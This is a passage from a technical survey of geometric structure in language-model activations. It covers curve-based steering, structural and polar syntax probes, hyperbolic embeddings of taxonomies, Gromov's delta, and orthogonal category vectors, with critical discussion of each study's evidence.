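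They compared two outputs $p$ and $q$ using the Hellinger distance, $\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\|\sqrt p-\sqrt q\|$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. When the model is confident, the outputs for almost any two different answers are close to 1 apart, so straight-line distance is uninformative here too. But the model gives most of its remaining probability to neighbouring days, which is enough to arrange the outputs in a loop. They added up small steps along each curve to get two tables of distances to correlate.

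| Task | Path length in activations | Straight line in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 9 × 9 cylinder | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Car position | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Each entry is the Pearson correlation with path length in the outputs. In the grid and cylinder tasks, Llama had to infer the layout from sequences of words in the prompt. The last row comes from a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The network's curve folds back on itself, so straight-line distance barely correlates with path length.

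Some of the agreement is to be expected. For the language tasks with a single sequence, both curves pass through the answers in an order the experimenters supplied, so both path lengths increase with the number of steps. Layer 28 is also near the end of a 32-layer model, where activations should already resemble the output. For the car, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the "output" probabilities from distances between activations, so the value of 0.99 is little evidence about behaviour. The near-perfect values for letters and ages are more informative, because they require the relative lengths of the steps to match closely as well as their order.

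### Steering along the curve

For each pair of answers, such as Monday and Thursday, Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the layer-28 activation with 50 successive points on a path from one answer's average to the other's. They did this along a straight line, the standard method in activation steering, and along the curve.

Steering along the curve moved the most likely answer from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Steering along the straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural the outputs were by adding up their distance from the curve of ordinary outputs. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For ages, it was 5.21 and 13.49. Averaged over the four tasks, the total was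 2.8 times as large along the straight line.

The days appear in order partly because the method's curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. A smooth curve through the same averages in a shuffled order would presumably produce the days in that order. Comparing the two curves would show whether adjacency matters, or only staying close to activations that the model normally produces.

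The reverse experiment avoids most of this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a path along the output curve and searched within 32 dimensions of the activation space for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths bent in much the same way as the activation curve. Their fit to that curve had an $R^2$ of 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months and 0.78 for letters, compared with 0.42, 0.32 and 0.23 for straight lines. The fit was weaker for ages, with an $R^2$ of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for straight lines.

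These interventions are better evidence than the city ones that a network uses its geometry, because moving along a curve changes the answer in the predicted order. The tasks are favourable, though, because the answer is itself a value of the feature. Wurgaft and colleagues say that concepts such as sycophancy, which affect outputs less directly, remain untested. Their method also needs labelled averages and a known order. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, remove that requirement by learning a geometry from the activations and computing shortest paths in it. Their method reliably reached the intended answer on four arithmetic tasks, but its paths produced more natural outputs than the alternatives only when there were few possible answers.

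## Syntax trees in sentence representations

The grammatical distance between two words changes from one sentence to the next, unlike the distance from Lyon to Geneva, which is the same in every text. A network that encodes grammatical distance has to compute it for each sentence, so researchers look for one fixed readout that gives the correct distances in any sentence.

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, its head. In "The cat chased a mouse", the verb "chased" is the root of the tree. "Cat" depends on "chased" as its subject and "mouse" as its object, while "The" depends on "cat" and "a" on "mouse". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, which is 1 for "cat" and "chased", 2 for "cat" and "mouse", and 4 for "The" and "a". Linguists have annotated many thousands of sentences this way in collections called treebanks, which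 supply the known distances.

### The structural probe

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019. It is a distance probe, so its training labels contain no positions. Let $h_i$ be the activation for word $i$ at one layer. A matrix $B$ with $k$ rows turns each activation into $k$ numbers, and the predicted distance between two words is the squared length of the difference. Training chooses $B$ to minimise the error over all pairs of words in all sentences,

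$$\min_B\ \sum_s \frac{1}{n_s^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_{ij}-\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2\,\Big|,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance in the tree and $n_s$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. Dividing by $n_s^2$ keeps long sentences, which have more pairs, from dominating. For a network with 768 numbers per activation and $k=64$, $B$ has about 49,000 weights.

One gets a tree from the predicted distances by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Kruskal's algorithm finds it by going through the word pairs from nearest to farthest and linking each pair unless the link would close a loop. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* that this returns the right tree whenever the distances are in the right order.

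Distances don't show which of two linked words is the head, so a separate probe predicts each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. This depth probe has its own matrix $C$ and predicts the depth of word $i$ as $\|Ch_i\|^2$. The shallower of two linked words is the head.

Most early tests used BERT, a 2018 Google model that is trained to fill in hidden words and processes the whole sentence at once. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) applied the probe to a version trained on 104 languages and measured the percentage of true links that the predicted tree contained.

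| | Neighbours linked in a chain | Random attention layers | Probe trained on ten other languages | Probe trained on the same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.5 | 57.4 | 68.9 | 80.1 |
| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 41.1 | 51.3 | 66.3 |
| Average of 11 | 47.9 | 52.9 | 70.4 | 76.8 |

The second column comes from fitting the probe to a network whose attention layers have random weights. Predicted distances also had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the true distances, compared with 0.65 for the random network. The probe worked best at the seventh or eighth of twelve layers. According to Chi and colleagues, these results closely match Hewitt and Manning's for an English-only BERT of the same size.

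### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it gave better results. There is also a geometric reason to square it, since most trees don't fit into Euclidean space with their true distances. In "She gave him books", three words depend on "gave". Each is at distance 1 from "gave" and 2 from the other two. "Gave" would therefore have to be halfway between "She" and "him" and also halfway between "She" and "books". That would put "him" and "books" at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. The conflict is similar to the one in the cycle of months.

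Squared distances remove the conflict. If "gave" is at the origin and the other words are at $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, each of them is 1 from "gave" and $\sqrt2$ from the others. The squared distances are then 1 and 2, as required.

Coenen, Reif and colleagues showed later in 2019 that this works for any tree. Give each link $e$ its own unit vector $u_e$, perpendicular to all the others, and place each word at the sum of the vectors on the path from the root. When we subtract the positions of two words, the links that their paths share cancel. What remains is one vector, with a plus or minus sign, for each link between them:

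$$\|x_i-x_j\|^2=\Big\|\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{path}(i,j)}\pm u_e\Big\|^2=d_{ij}.$$

In such a layout, words 1, 2, 3 and 4 links apart in the tree have straight-line distances of 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, so it preserves the order of tree distances but not their proportions. It needs $n-1$ dimensions for $n$ words, so 64 dimensions are enough for a sentence of up to 65 words. Chi and colleagues found no further gain beyond about 64 or 128 dimensions.

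The squared length of each vector in this layout is also the word's depth, so one matrix could serve both probes. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, found something close to this in BERT-large. They split $B$ into a rotation, shared between tasks, and a separate scaling of each rotated direction for each task. When they trained several tasks together, 48 of the 62 directions used for depth were also used for distance. When they removed the rotation and scaled the raw entries of the activations, the correlation for distance fell from 0.84 to 0.51, so the tree information isn't aligned with individual entries.

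### Direction and type as angles

The structural probe gives "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" the same tree with the nouns swapped. Knowing who chases whom requires the type of each link, such as subject or object. Chi and colleagues found a hint of how BERT encodes these types. They applied $B$ to the word vectors, then subtracted each dependent's vector from its head's. In both English and French, the differences formed clusters that largely matched linguists' types, although the probe had never received labels for them.

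Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, built this into a probe. Their polar probe keeps the structural probe's loss and adds a second one for the difference vectors $v=B(h_{\text{head}}-h_{\text{dependent}})$ of linked words:

$$\sum_{v,v'}\big(\cos(v,v')-[\text{same type}]\big)^2,$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two links have the same type and 0 otherwise. Subject links should therefore all point one way, and object links should point in a perpendicular direction. To classify a new link, one compares its vector with the average vector for each type. The best-aligned average gives the type, and the sign of the cosine shows which word is the head.

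On held-out English sentences, the polar probe aligned two links of the same type better than two links of different types 95% of the time. The figure was 74% for the structural probe, 80% for raw activations, and 50%, or chance, for a polar probe on a network with random weights. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that raw activations score well because verbs cluster together, as do nouns. Such clusters should separate determiner links from subject links, but not subject links from object links.

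A stricter score counts a link only if its type and direction are also right. By this measure, the polar probe reached 70% on BERT-large, 63% on Llama-2-7B and 61% on Mistral-7B, an open model of similar size. Its score on Llama was nearly double the structural probe's. BERT-large has only 340 million parameters, but its activation for each word can depend on the whole sentence, whereas in the other two models it depends only on that word and the ones before it.

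The two losses can't both reach zero. In "big red dog", the same type of link connects each adjective to "dog", so both links should have the same vector. That would put "big" and "red" at the same point, although they are two links apart in the tree. Training has to balance the two losses, but this seems to do little harm, since the polar probe recovered about as many links as the structural probe.

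### Does the probe do the parsing?

Both probes learn from annotated trees, so the grammar they recover might come from $B$ rather than the network. This is a real concern because a probe recovered 57% of English links from a network whose attention layers were random and whose only trained parts were its token and position vectors.

The structural probe's success is unlikely to be due to memorisation. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained the probe on randomly generated trees, its distances had a correlation of only 0.24 with those trees, even on the training sentences. For real trees, the correlation was 0.84 on sentences outside the training set. But the probe could still have learned some general rules of English.

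Transfer between languages is better evidence against this. A probe trained on ten languages recovered, on average, 70% of the links in an eleventh. Its gain over the baselines was about 70% of the gain from a probe trained on the eleventh language. It wasn't trained on that language's trees, so it can't have learned the vocabulary from them. Chi and colleagues also trained probes on languages in which adjectives nearly always come before the noun, then tested them on French, which has both orders. The probes recovered 84% of the links to adjectives before the noun and 86% of those to adjectives after it. The network itself must be aligning these languages to some extent. The alignment is weakest for Chinese, where the transferred probe was only 7 points above the better baseline.

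Hall Maudslay and colleagues raised a different objection, that a simple parser does better with the same matrix. Their parser computes distances from $B$ exactly as the structural probe does. Only the loss is different:

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in T} d_B(i,j)\;-\;\min_{T'}\sum_{(i,j)\in T'} d_B(i,j),$$

where $T$ is the true tree, $T'$ is any tree over the same words and $d_B$ is the predicted distance. The loss is zero when the true tree is a minimum spanning tree. For this, linked words only need to be near each other and all other pairs far apart. On multilingual BERT, the parser recovered more links than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, by 11 points in English. The structural probe's distances, however, correlated better with the true ones in all nine.

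Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer counting links, because nobody had argued for the correlation. They have a good case if the question is how much syntax one can read linearly from BERT, and the parser's success means that the structural probe underestimates that amount. But a parser that sorts word pairs into near and far tests only whether activations encode which words are near each other. One needs the correlation to find out whether activations also keep words three links apart closer than words five links apart.

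Another objection is that syntactic probes may rely partly on meaning. Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell reported in 2021 that the probes don't generalise well to "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar intact but replace real words with invented ones. A probe that relied only on syntax should hardly be affected. The best available reply is indirect. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found little difference in accuracy between links joining words that were predictable to the model and links joining words that weren't. Both findings could be right, because an unexpected real word still has a familiar part of speech, while an invented word may not.

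### How much depends on word distance

Most linked words are close together in the sentence, so a probe could score well by favouring neighbours. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They inserted adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The cat quickly and silently walks", which leaves the link between them unchanged. Accuracy on that link had already dropped about 40 percentage points at a distance of only three words. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's.

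Accuracy also falls with depth in the tree. In ordinary text, the probes recover links ten levels down no better than raw activations do. When depth and word distance conflict, word distance matters more. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", "fox protects" is the deepest subject-verb pair but also the closest together, and the probes recover such inner pairs best.

Even in a simple sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe often links the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". A tree has a fixed number of links, so the extra one replaces another, usually the one between "cabinet" and "to". The error is more common when both nouns agree with the verb in number. People make similar mistakes, but seldom in sentences this short. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the training data, in which most links join adjacent words, and say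 the models themselves may not encode every tree correctly.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, broke the score down by type of link. They used American newspaper text and five models, including BERT-base and the much larger GPT-J-6B. Probes recovered 81.5% of all links from BERT-base and 78.3% from GPT-J-6B. Links in set phrases such as "as well as" and links to passive auxiliaries were among the easiest to recover. The hardest included links from a main verb to the verb of an adverbial clause, such as the link between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them".

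For BERT-base, they fitted the share of links recovered, across 42 types, as

$$1.05-0.25\,\mu+0.16\,\sigma-0.08\,H,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of word distance for that type. Doubling every distance therefore lowers the share by about 17 points. $H$ measures how varied the heads are, in bits, and counts similar words as partly the same. Two unrelated heads that are equally common give 1 bit, but only 0.42 if their similarity is 0.5. Each extra bit costs about 8 points.

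This formula accounts for 74% of the variation between types in BERT-base and 61 to 75% in the other models. The effect of $H$ suggests that the encoding is less abstract than a grammarian's tree, since a subject link should be the same relation whatever the verb. Links to clauses, such as "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies", are one exception to the effect of distance. BERT's accuracy on them hardly changes with distance, although they span the widest range of distances.

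The formula explains why some types of link are easier to recover than others, but it does not by itself explain the probe's overall success. In Chi and colleagues' test, linking each word to the next recovers only 41.5% of English links, about half as many as the probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues likewise found that probes do far better than a baseline that uses only word positions.

Vigneaux and colleagues also probed a model that other researchers had trained on sentences with their words shuffled. The probe recovered at most 9.3% of links, which is roughly chance, because a random tree over $n$ words contains a given link with probability $2/n$. Knowing which words tend to share a sentence therefore gives almost no help in finding the links. The 57% for random attention layers probably came mostly from the position vectors, which were intact in that network.

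### Unequal distances and the question of use

Errors in the predicted distances can also contain grammatical information. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) tested a probe on triples of sentences such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" The subject and verb of the inner clause are one link apart in the syntax tree of all three sentences. At most layers in each of 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, the probe nevertheless predicted the shortest distance between them in the third sentence and the longest in the second.

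Word distance can't explain the first difference, because the two words are adjacent in both sentences. Chen and Chin attribute it to phases, units of structure in Noam Chomsky's later theory of grammar. They treat a finite clause such as "he ate" as a completed unit whose words the network binds together. A simpler explanation is that "he ate" looks more like a typical subject and verb.

Chen and Chin tested the phase account with a causal intervention. They kept the words of a sentence but replaced the activation of its main verb with one from a matching sentence, for example "think" in place of "expect". If the account is right, this should bring the inner subject and verb closer together and move "what" farther from the subject, and the reverse swap should do the opposite. All four changes occurred in 8 of the 13 models. The inner clause stayed the same, so its wording can't explain the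 changes. But Chen and Chin chose the layers for this comparison where the original effects were strongest, and they have no explanation for the models that behaved differently.

The intervention shows that one word's activation affects the distances between later ones, but Chen and Chin leave open whether the model's choice of words depends on those distances. They cite a 2025 comparison of 32 models by Agarwal and colleagues, in which the accuracy of structural probes did not predict how well a model distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. A model could still use the tree in ways that such a comparison would miss, but the evidence of use is weaker here than in the steering experiments on weekdays and months.

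## Taxonomies and hyperbolic space

A syntax tree rarely has more than a few dozen words, but a taxonomy can have tens of thousands of entries. In the noun hierarchy of WordNet, a database of English, a dog is a kind of carnivore, a carnivore is a kind of mammal, and so on up to the most general terms. As in a syntax tree, the distance between two entries is the number of links on the path between them.

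A flat map soon runs out of room for a taxonomy. Suppose every category has three subcategories, and we draw the root at the centre with each level one unit farther out. Level 10 has $3^{10}=59{,}049$ categories, but a circle of radius 10 has a circumference of only 62.8 units, which leaves about 0.001 per category. Two entries whose only common ancestor is the root, 20 links apart, can almost touch. Adding dimensions helps, because volume in $d$ dimensions grows as $r^d$, but for any fixed $d$ the tree's exponential growth eventually overtakes it.

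In the hyperbolic plane, a circle of radius $r$ has circumference $2\pi\sinh r=\pi(e^r-e^{-r})$. At radius 10 this is about 69,000 units, or 1.2 per category. *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (Nickel and Kiela, 2017) describes hyperbolic space as a continuous version of a tree.

People have concluded from this fit that embeddings trained in hyperbolic space represent taxonomies well, that ordinary language-model activations have tree-like distances, and that language models compute with hyperbolic geometry. The evidence for these three claims differs considerably.

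### Distance in the Poincaré ball

The Poincaré ball is a picture of hyperbolic space inside an ordinary ball of radius 1. The distance between two points is

$$d(u,v)=\operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(1+\frac{2\,\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right).$$

The denominator shrinks towards the rim, so a small gap there represents a large distance. Put the root of a taxonomy at the centre, a category at $(0.8,0)$, and two of its subcategories at $(0.98,0.1)$ and $(0.98,-0.1)$. On paper, the siblings are 0.20 apart and each is 0.21 from its parent. Their hyperbolic distances are

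$$d(\text{siblings})=\operatorname{arcosh}\!\Big(1+\tfrac{2(0.04)}{0.0296^2}\Big)=5.22,\qquad d(\text{parent, child})=\operatorname{arcosh}\!\Big(1+\tfrac{2(0.0424)}{0.36\times0.0296}\Big)=2.88.$$

In a tree, siblings are twice as far from each other as from their parent. In this example, the ratio is 1.81 using hyperbolic distance and 0.97 using Euclidean distance. The hyperbolic ratio is closer to 2 because the shortest hyperbolic path between the siblings bends inward and passes near the parent.

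Longer links bring the ratio closer to 2. If two links of length $\tau$ meet at an angle $\theta$, the distance between their far ends is approximately $2\tau+2\ln\sin(\theta/2)$ for large $\tau$. At 120 degrees, the second term is −0.29 regardless of $\tau$. The distance between siblings is therefore 95% of the correct value when $\tau=3$ and 99.5% when $\tau=30$. On a flat sheet, it would be 87% for any link length.

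Sarkar used this property in 2011 to embed any finite tree in the hyperbolic plane with as little distortion as one likes. As *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning* (2026) describes the method, it spreads the children of each node around it so that their subtrees occupy nearly separate cones. *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2018) gives the link length required. If no node has more than $m$ links, then

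$$\tau=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\cdot 2\ln\frac{m}{\pi/2}$$

keeps the worst-case distortion, the ratio between the most stretched and the most compressed distance, below $1+\varepsilon$.

The drawback is that the coordinates need high numerical precision. For ten links per node and a distortion of at most 1.1, $\tau$ is about 41. A point that far from the centre is $4\times10^{-18}$ from the rim, too close to distinguish from it in standard 64-bit floating point. The number of digits required grows with the length of the longest path, so deep taxonomies are harder to embed than bushy ones.

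### Embeddings trained to be hyperbolic

Nickel and Kiela used gradient descent to learn positions in hyperbolic space for WordNet's nouns. They trained on pairs of nouns in which one is a kind of the other, directly or through intermediate categories. Training moves related nouns together and unrelated nouns apart, but it doesn't use information about which noun in a pair is more general. General terms can still end up near the centre, because a point there is fairly close to everything.

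They ordered all nouns by their distance from a given noun and scored each embedding by how highly the related nouns ranked. A perfect score is 1 for both mean rank and average precision.

| Embedding | Dimensions | Mean rank, all pairs in training | Average precision | Mean rank, tested pairs held out | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 5 | 4.9 | 0.82 | 5.7 | 0.83 |
| Hyperbolic | 200 | 3.8 | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.86 |
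| Flat | 5 | 3,542 | 0.02 | 3,311 | 0.02 |
| Flat | 200 | 1,157 | 0.17 | 82 | 0.49 |

A five-dimensional hyperbolic embedding does nearly as well as a 200-dimensional one, which is good evidence that hyperbolic space suits this task. The flat scores are less convincing because the 200-dimensional flat embedding did far better on pairs left out of training than on pairs included in it. That looks more like a problem with the training than a limit of flat space.

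Other geometries can also represent taxonomies. *Graph Embedding with Shifted Inner Product Similarity and Its Improved Approximation Capability* (2018) used ordinary dot products plus one extra number per word. On 4,027 animal nouns, this beat Poincaré embeddings in 2 and 20 dimensions and roughly matched them in 5 and 10. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) represents each word as a subspace and reports better WordNet reconstruction than ten-dimensional hyperbolic embeddings, though it uses 64 or 128 dimensions. *The Geometry of Meaning* (2025) reports a perfect embedding of 82,115 nouns in three-dimensional Minkowski spacetime, the geometry of special relativity. In this embedding, the hierarchy determines which points can causally influence which others.

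All of these tests check whether an embedding can recover which nouns are related. This is closer to preserving neighbourhoods than preserving distances. A high score doesn't show that the embedding places entries eight links apart twice as far from each other as entries four links apart.

### Measuring tree-likeness with Gromov's delta

Gromov's delta measures how far a distance matrix is from that of a tree. It requires no embedding and no knowledge of which tree to look for. Take any four items and pair them up in the three possible ways. For each pairing, add the two distances, then sort the sums as $s_1\le s_2\le s_3$. For these four items,

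$$\delta=\tfrac12\,(s_3-s_2).$$

In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. Suppose dogs and wolves share one parent, oaks and pines share another, and both parents link directly to the root. Siblings are 2 links apart and all other pairs are 4 apart, so the sums are 4, 8 and 8, and $\delta=0$. For Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm, the towns at the corners of the 3 by 4 km rectangle, the sums are 6, 8 and 10 km, and $\delta=1$ km.

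The delta of a whole matrix is the largest value over all sets of four points. A rectangle ten times larger has a delta ten times larger, so, as *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) notes, flat space of two or more dimensions has no finite delta. Hyperbolic space has a finite delta, however far apart the points are. To compare matrices whose distances are on different scales, researchers divide delta by the largest distance in the matrix, and many also multiply by two so that the result runs from 0 to 1.

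A thousand items contain 41 billion sets of four. *Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity* (2025) reports that the best known exact algorithm takes time on the order of $n^{3.69}$, so most studies check only a sample of the sets. Some also report the average delta instead of the maximum, and the average can be much lower. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) calculated delta for output-based distances between whole models. The average was 0.015 of the largest distance, and the maximum was 0.12 to 0.16.

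### Are ordinary activations tree-like?

In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how tree-like activations are in ten open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt and layer, they sampled 2,000 sets of four tokens and calculated delta from the straight-line distances between activations. They conclude that activations are far from tree-like in the middle layers and closer to a tree in the last layers.

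The $\delta$ values that Yang and colleagues report can't be right as described. For straight-line distances, the worst four points are the corners of a square, where $\delta$ is 0.29 of the diagonal. (This follows from Ptolemy's inequality, by which the product of a quadrilateral's diagonals is at most the sum of the products of its opposite sides.) So no value can exceed 0.29, or 0.59 on the doubled scale, yet they report medians of about 0.995 for the middle layers of one model and up to 0.69 for last layers. The differences between layers may still reflect something real, but it's hard to know what. The measurements also concern the tokens within a prompt, so even correct values would be weak evidence about taxonomies.

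A low delta would be difficult to interpret in any case, because random vectors also have one. If activations had 4,096 independent, normally distributed entries, all distances would be nearly equal and so would the three sums. The average delta would then be about 0.005 of the largest distance, lower than the 0.015 for distances between models. Such vectors do resemble a tree, but the tree is a star, with every item on its own branch and no hierarchy. Two tight clusters that are far apart also have a low delta, because the two largest sums are nearly equal for any two items from one cluster and two from the other.

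Flat space can also give a low $\delta$. Syntax trees can be laid out in flat space so that squared distances match tree distances. In the dog–wolf–oak–pine example, the same layout puts siblings at distance $\sqrt2$ and other pairs of leaves at distance 2. The three sums are 2.83, 4 and 4, and because the two largest are equal, $\delta$ is exactly zero. A useful test would compare a model's $\delta$ with values for shuffled or random activations and for clusters that contain no further levels.

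The choice of distance also affects the result. Yang and colleagues compared a general model with a version trained for programming, using the text of programs each had generated. The programming version had the lower delta under all four distances they tried, but the gap ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 depending on the distance.

### Hyperbolic probes of BERT

A hyperbolic probe tests whether activations can be transformed so that their hyperbolic distances match a known tree. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) built one for syntax trees in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*. A linear map takes each activation to 64 numbers, a fixed nonlinear function moves the result into the Poincaré ball, and a second learned matrix adjusts it there. The probe is trained to make the squared hyperbolic distance between two words match the number of links between them in the tree.

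| Input | Links recovered, flat probe | Links recovered, hyperbolic probe | Rank correlation, flat | Rank correlation, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 26.8% | 25.8% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Word positions only | 48.9% | 45.7% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 85.9% | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The hyperbolic probe's gains over the flat one were largest for long sentences and for types of link that span many words. It did no better than the flat probe on the two inputs without syntactic information, so Chen and colleagues argue that its advantage doesn't come simply from doing more of the parsing itself. When they reduced the curvature towards zero, its scores fell to those of the flat probe. They suggest that BERT's syntactic geometry may not be Euclidean.

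The results support only the weaker conclusion that the information is easier to extract with a nonlinear readout, which fits a few points better. BERT's activations are ordinary vectors, and the curvature comes from the probe. Hall Maudslay and colleagues similarly recovered more links by changing only the loss. Squaring the distances also removes much of the reason for using curved space, since squared distances in a flat space can match tree distances exactly.

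There seems to be no direct evidence that any language model computes with hyperbolic geometry. Yang and colleagues list several recent proposals to fine-tune language models with hyperbolic operations or to build such operations in, but those are designs for new models. Evidence about an ordinary model would require an intervention, such as moving the activation for "dog" along a hyperbolic path towards "mammal" and checking whether the model's answers pass through "carnivore" more reliably than along a straight line.

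### Right angles instead of curvature

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, describe a way for flat space to hold a taxonomy, and report finding no connection to hyperbolic geometry. They study the last step of a language model, which takes the dot product of the final activation $\lambda$ with an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$ and turns these products into probabilities. As with other linear steps, the model's behaviour doesn't fix the angles between these vectors, so Park and colleagues choose the coordinates by whitening:

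$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y)-\bar\gamma\big).$$

This makes the output vectors uncorrelated and equally spread in all directions.

They then look for a vector $\ell_w$ for each category $w$. Adding $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to the activation should make animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "cat". This changes the log-odds of word $y_1$ over word $y_0$ by $\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(g(y_1)-g(y_0))$, so all animal words must have the same dot product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, say $b$. All other words must share another value, which can be made zero by choosing a suitable origin. Scaling the vector so that $\|\ell_{\text{animal}}\|^2=b$ fixes its length.

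A right angle follows. If the vector for a subcategory $z$ is an average of its members' output vectors, its dot product with $\ell_w$ is also $b$, so

$$\ell_w\cdot(\ell_z-\ell_w)=b-b=0.$$

Park and colleagues prove from their definitions, without assuming averages, that the step from animal to mammal is perpendicular to the animal vector, and so is the difference between mammal and bird. They also show that three mutually exclusive categories whose probabilities the model can set freely must form a triangle, four a tetrahedron, and $k$ a simplex, the equivalent shape in $k-1$ dimensions. If the categories lay on one line, moving along it to raise one category's probability would always change the ratio between the others.

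In the simplest version, every step down the taxonomy has length 1 and is perpendicular to all others, as in the flat layout for syntax trees. Sibling categories just below a top-level category have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both of their vectors include their parent's vector, while categories under different top-level categories have a similarity of 0.

Park and colleagues tested the account on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, and found similar results for the nouns in LLaMA-3-8B. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The other 30% had roughly the predicted dot product with that vector, while random words had dot products near zero. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the dot products for the held-out words also fell to near zero. Cosine similarity between categories also reflected their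 distance in WordNet, including between sibling categories.

Park and colleagues also added the plant-to-animal direction to the final activation. This raised the log-odds of animal over plant words by 5.1 on average and changed the log-odds of reptile over mammal words by only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds between individual reptile and mammal words often shifted by a factor of three. As they note, these changes don't depend on the input. The changes follow arithmetically from the output vectors, and the category vectors were fitted to some of those same vectors. They therefore add little evidence that the model uses the taxonomy in reaching its answer.

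### Made-up categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that right angles and simplices appear almost everywhere after whitening. They ran the same code on five nonsense categories, each a list of around a hundred unrelated things, and found the same geometry. They also found it with random output vectors from an untrained model.

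A six-token vocabulary shows why. With at least six dimensions, whitening can make all six vectors perpendicular and of length 1. Call the first three tokens, with vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, "bleggs" and the first alone a "lant". The average blegg vector is $(a+b+c)/3$. Its dot product with $a$ and its squared length are both $\frac13$, so it is perpendicular to the difference between the lant and blegg vectors, as predicted, although the categories mean nothing. Golechha and colleagues write the category vector as a sum, which doesn't give this right angle, but the average does. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so exact right angles aren't guaranteed, but two random directions in that space have a typical cosine of 0.02.

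They also find that words for joy are perpendicular to the sadness vector, though one might expect them to point in the opposite direction. Park and colleagues' definition requires this, since every word outside a category should have a dot product of zero with the category's vector. As a result, this geometry can't distinguish an opposite from something unrelated.

Park and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They observed that shuffled vectors also give right angles, because a subcategory's words are a subset of its parent's. To break this link, they drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category. The cosine stayed near zero for the real vectors but dropped to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. That drop is expected by chance, since the cosine for averages of random vectors should be −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 if it has three times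 as many.

Real vectors avoid the drop because words in a category share a common component, so different samples give similar averages. The control therefore detects genuine clusters. But nested clusters with unrelated offsets would also give right angles in 2,048 dimensions, so the angles add little evidence for a taxonomy. The held-out words and the similarity between siblings are better evidence. The nonsense categories don't weaken it, because a list of unrelated words gives no way to predict which other words belong.

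*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces this kind of geometry to word statistics. The eigenvector account of word embeddings that Karkada and colleagues use for months suggests how that could work. Suppose the normalised co-occurrence of dog, wolf, oak and pine is 1 for a word with itself, $p$ for siblings and $q$ for other pairs. The eigenvectors of the table are then

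$$(1,1,1,1),\quad(1,1,-1,-1),\quad(1,-1,0,0),\quad(0,0,1,-1).$$

One direction separates animals from plants, and two others separate the siblings within each group. The three directions are perpendicular without whitening, so a symmetrical taxonomy in the text would be enough to produce the right angles.

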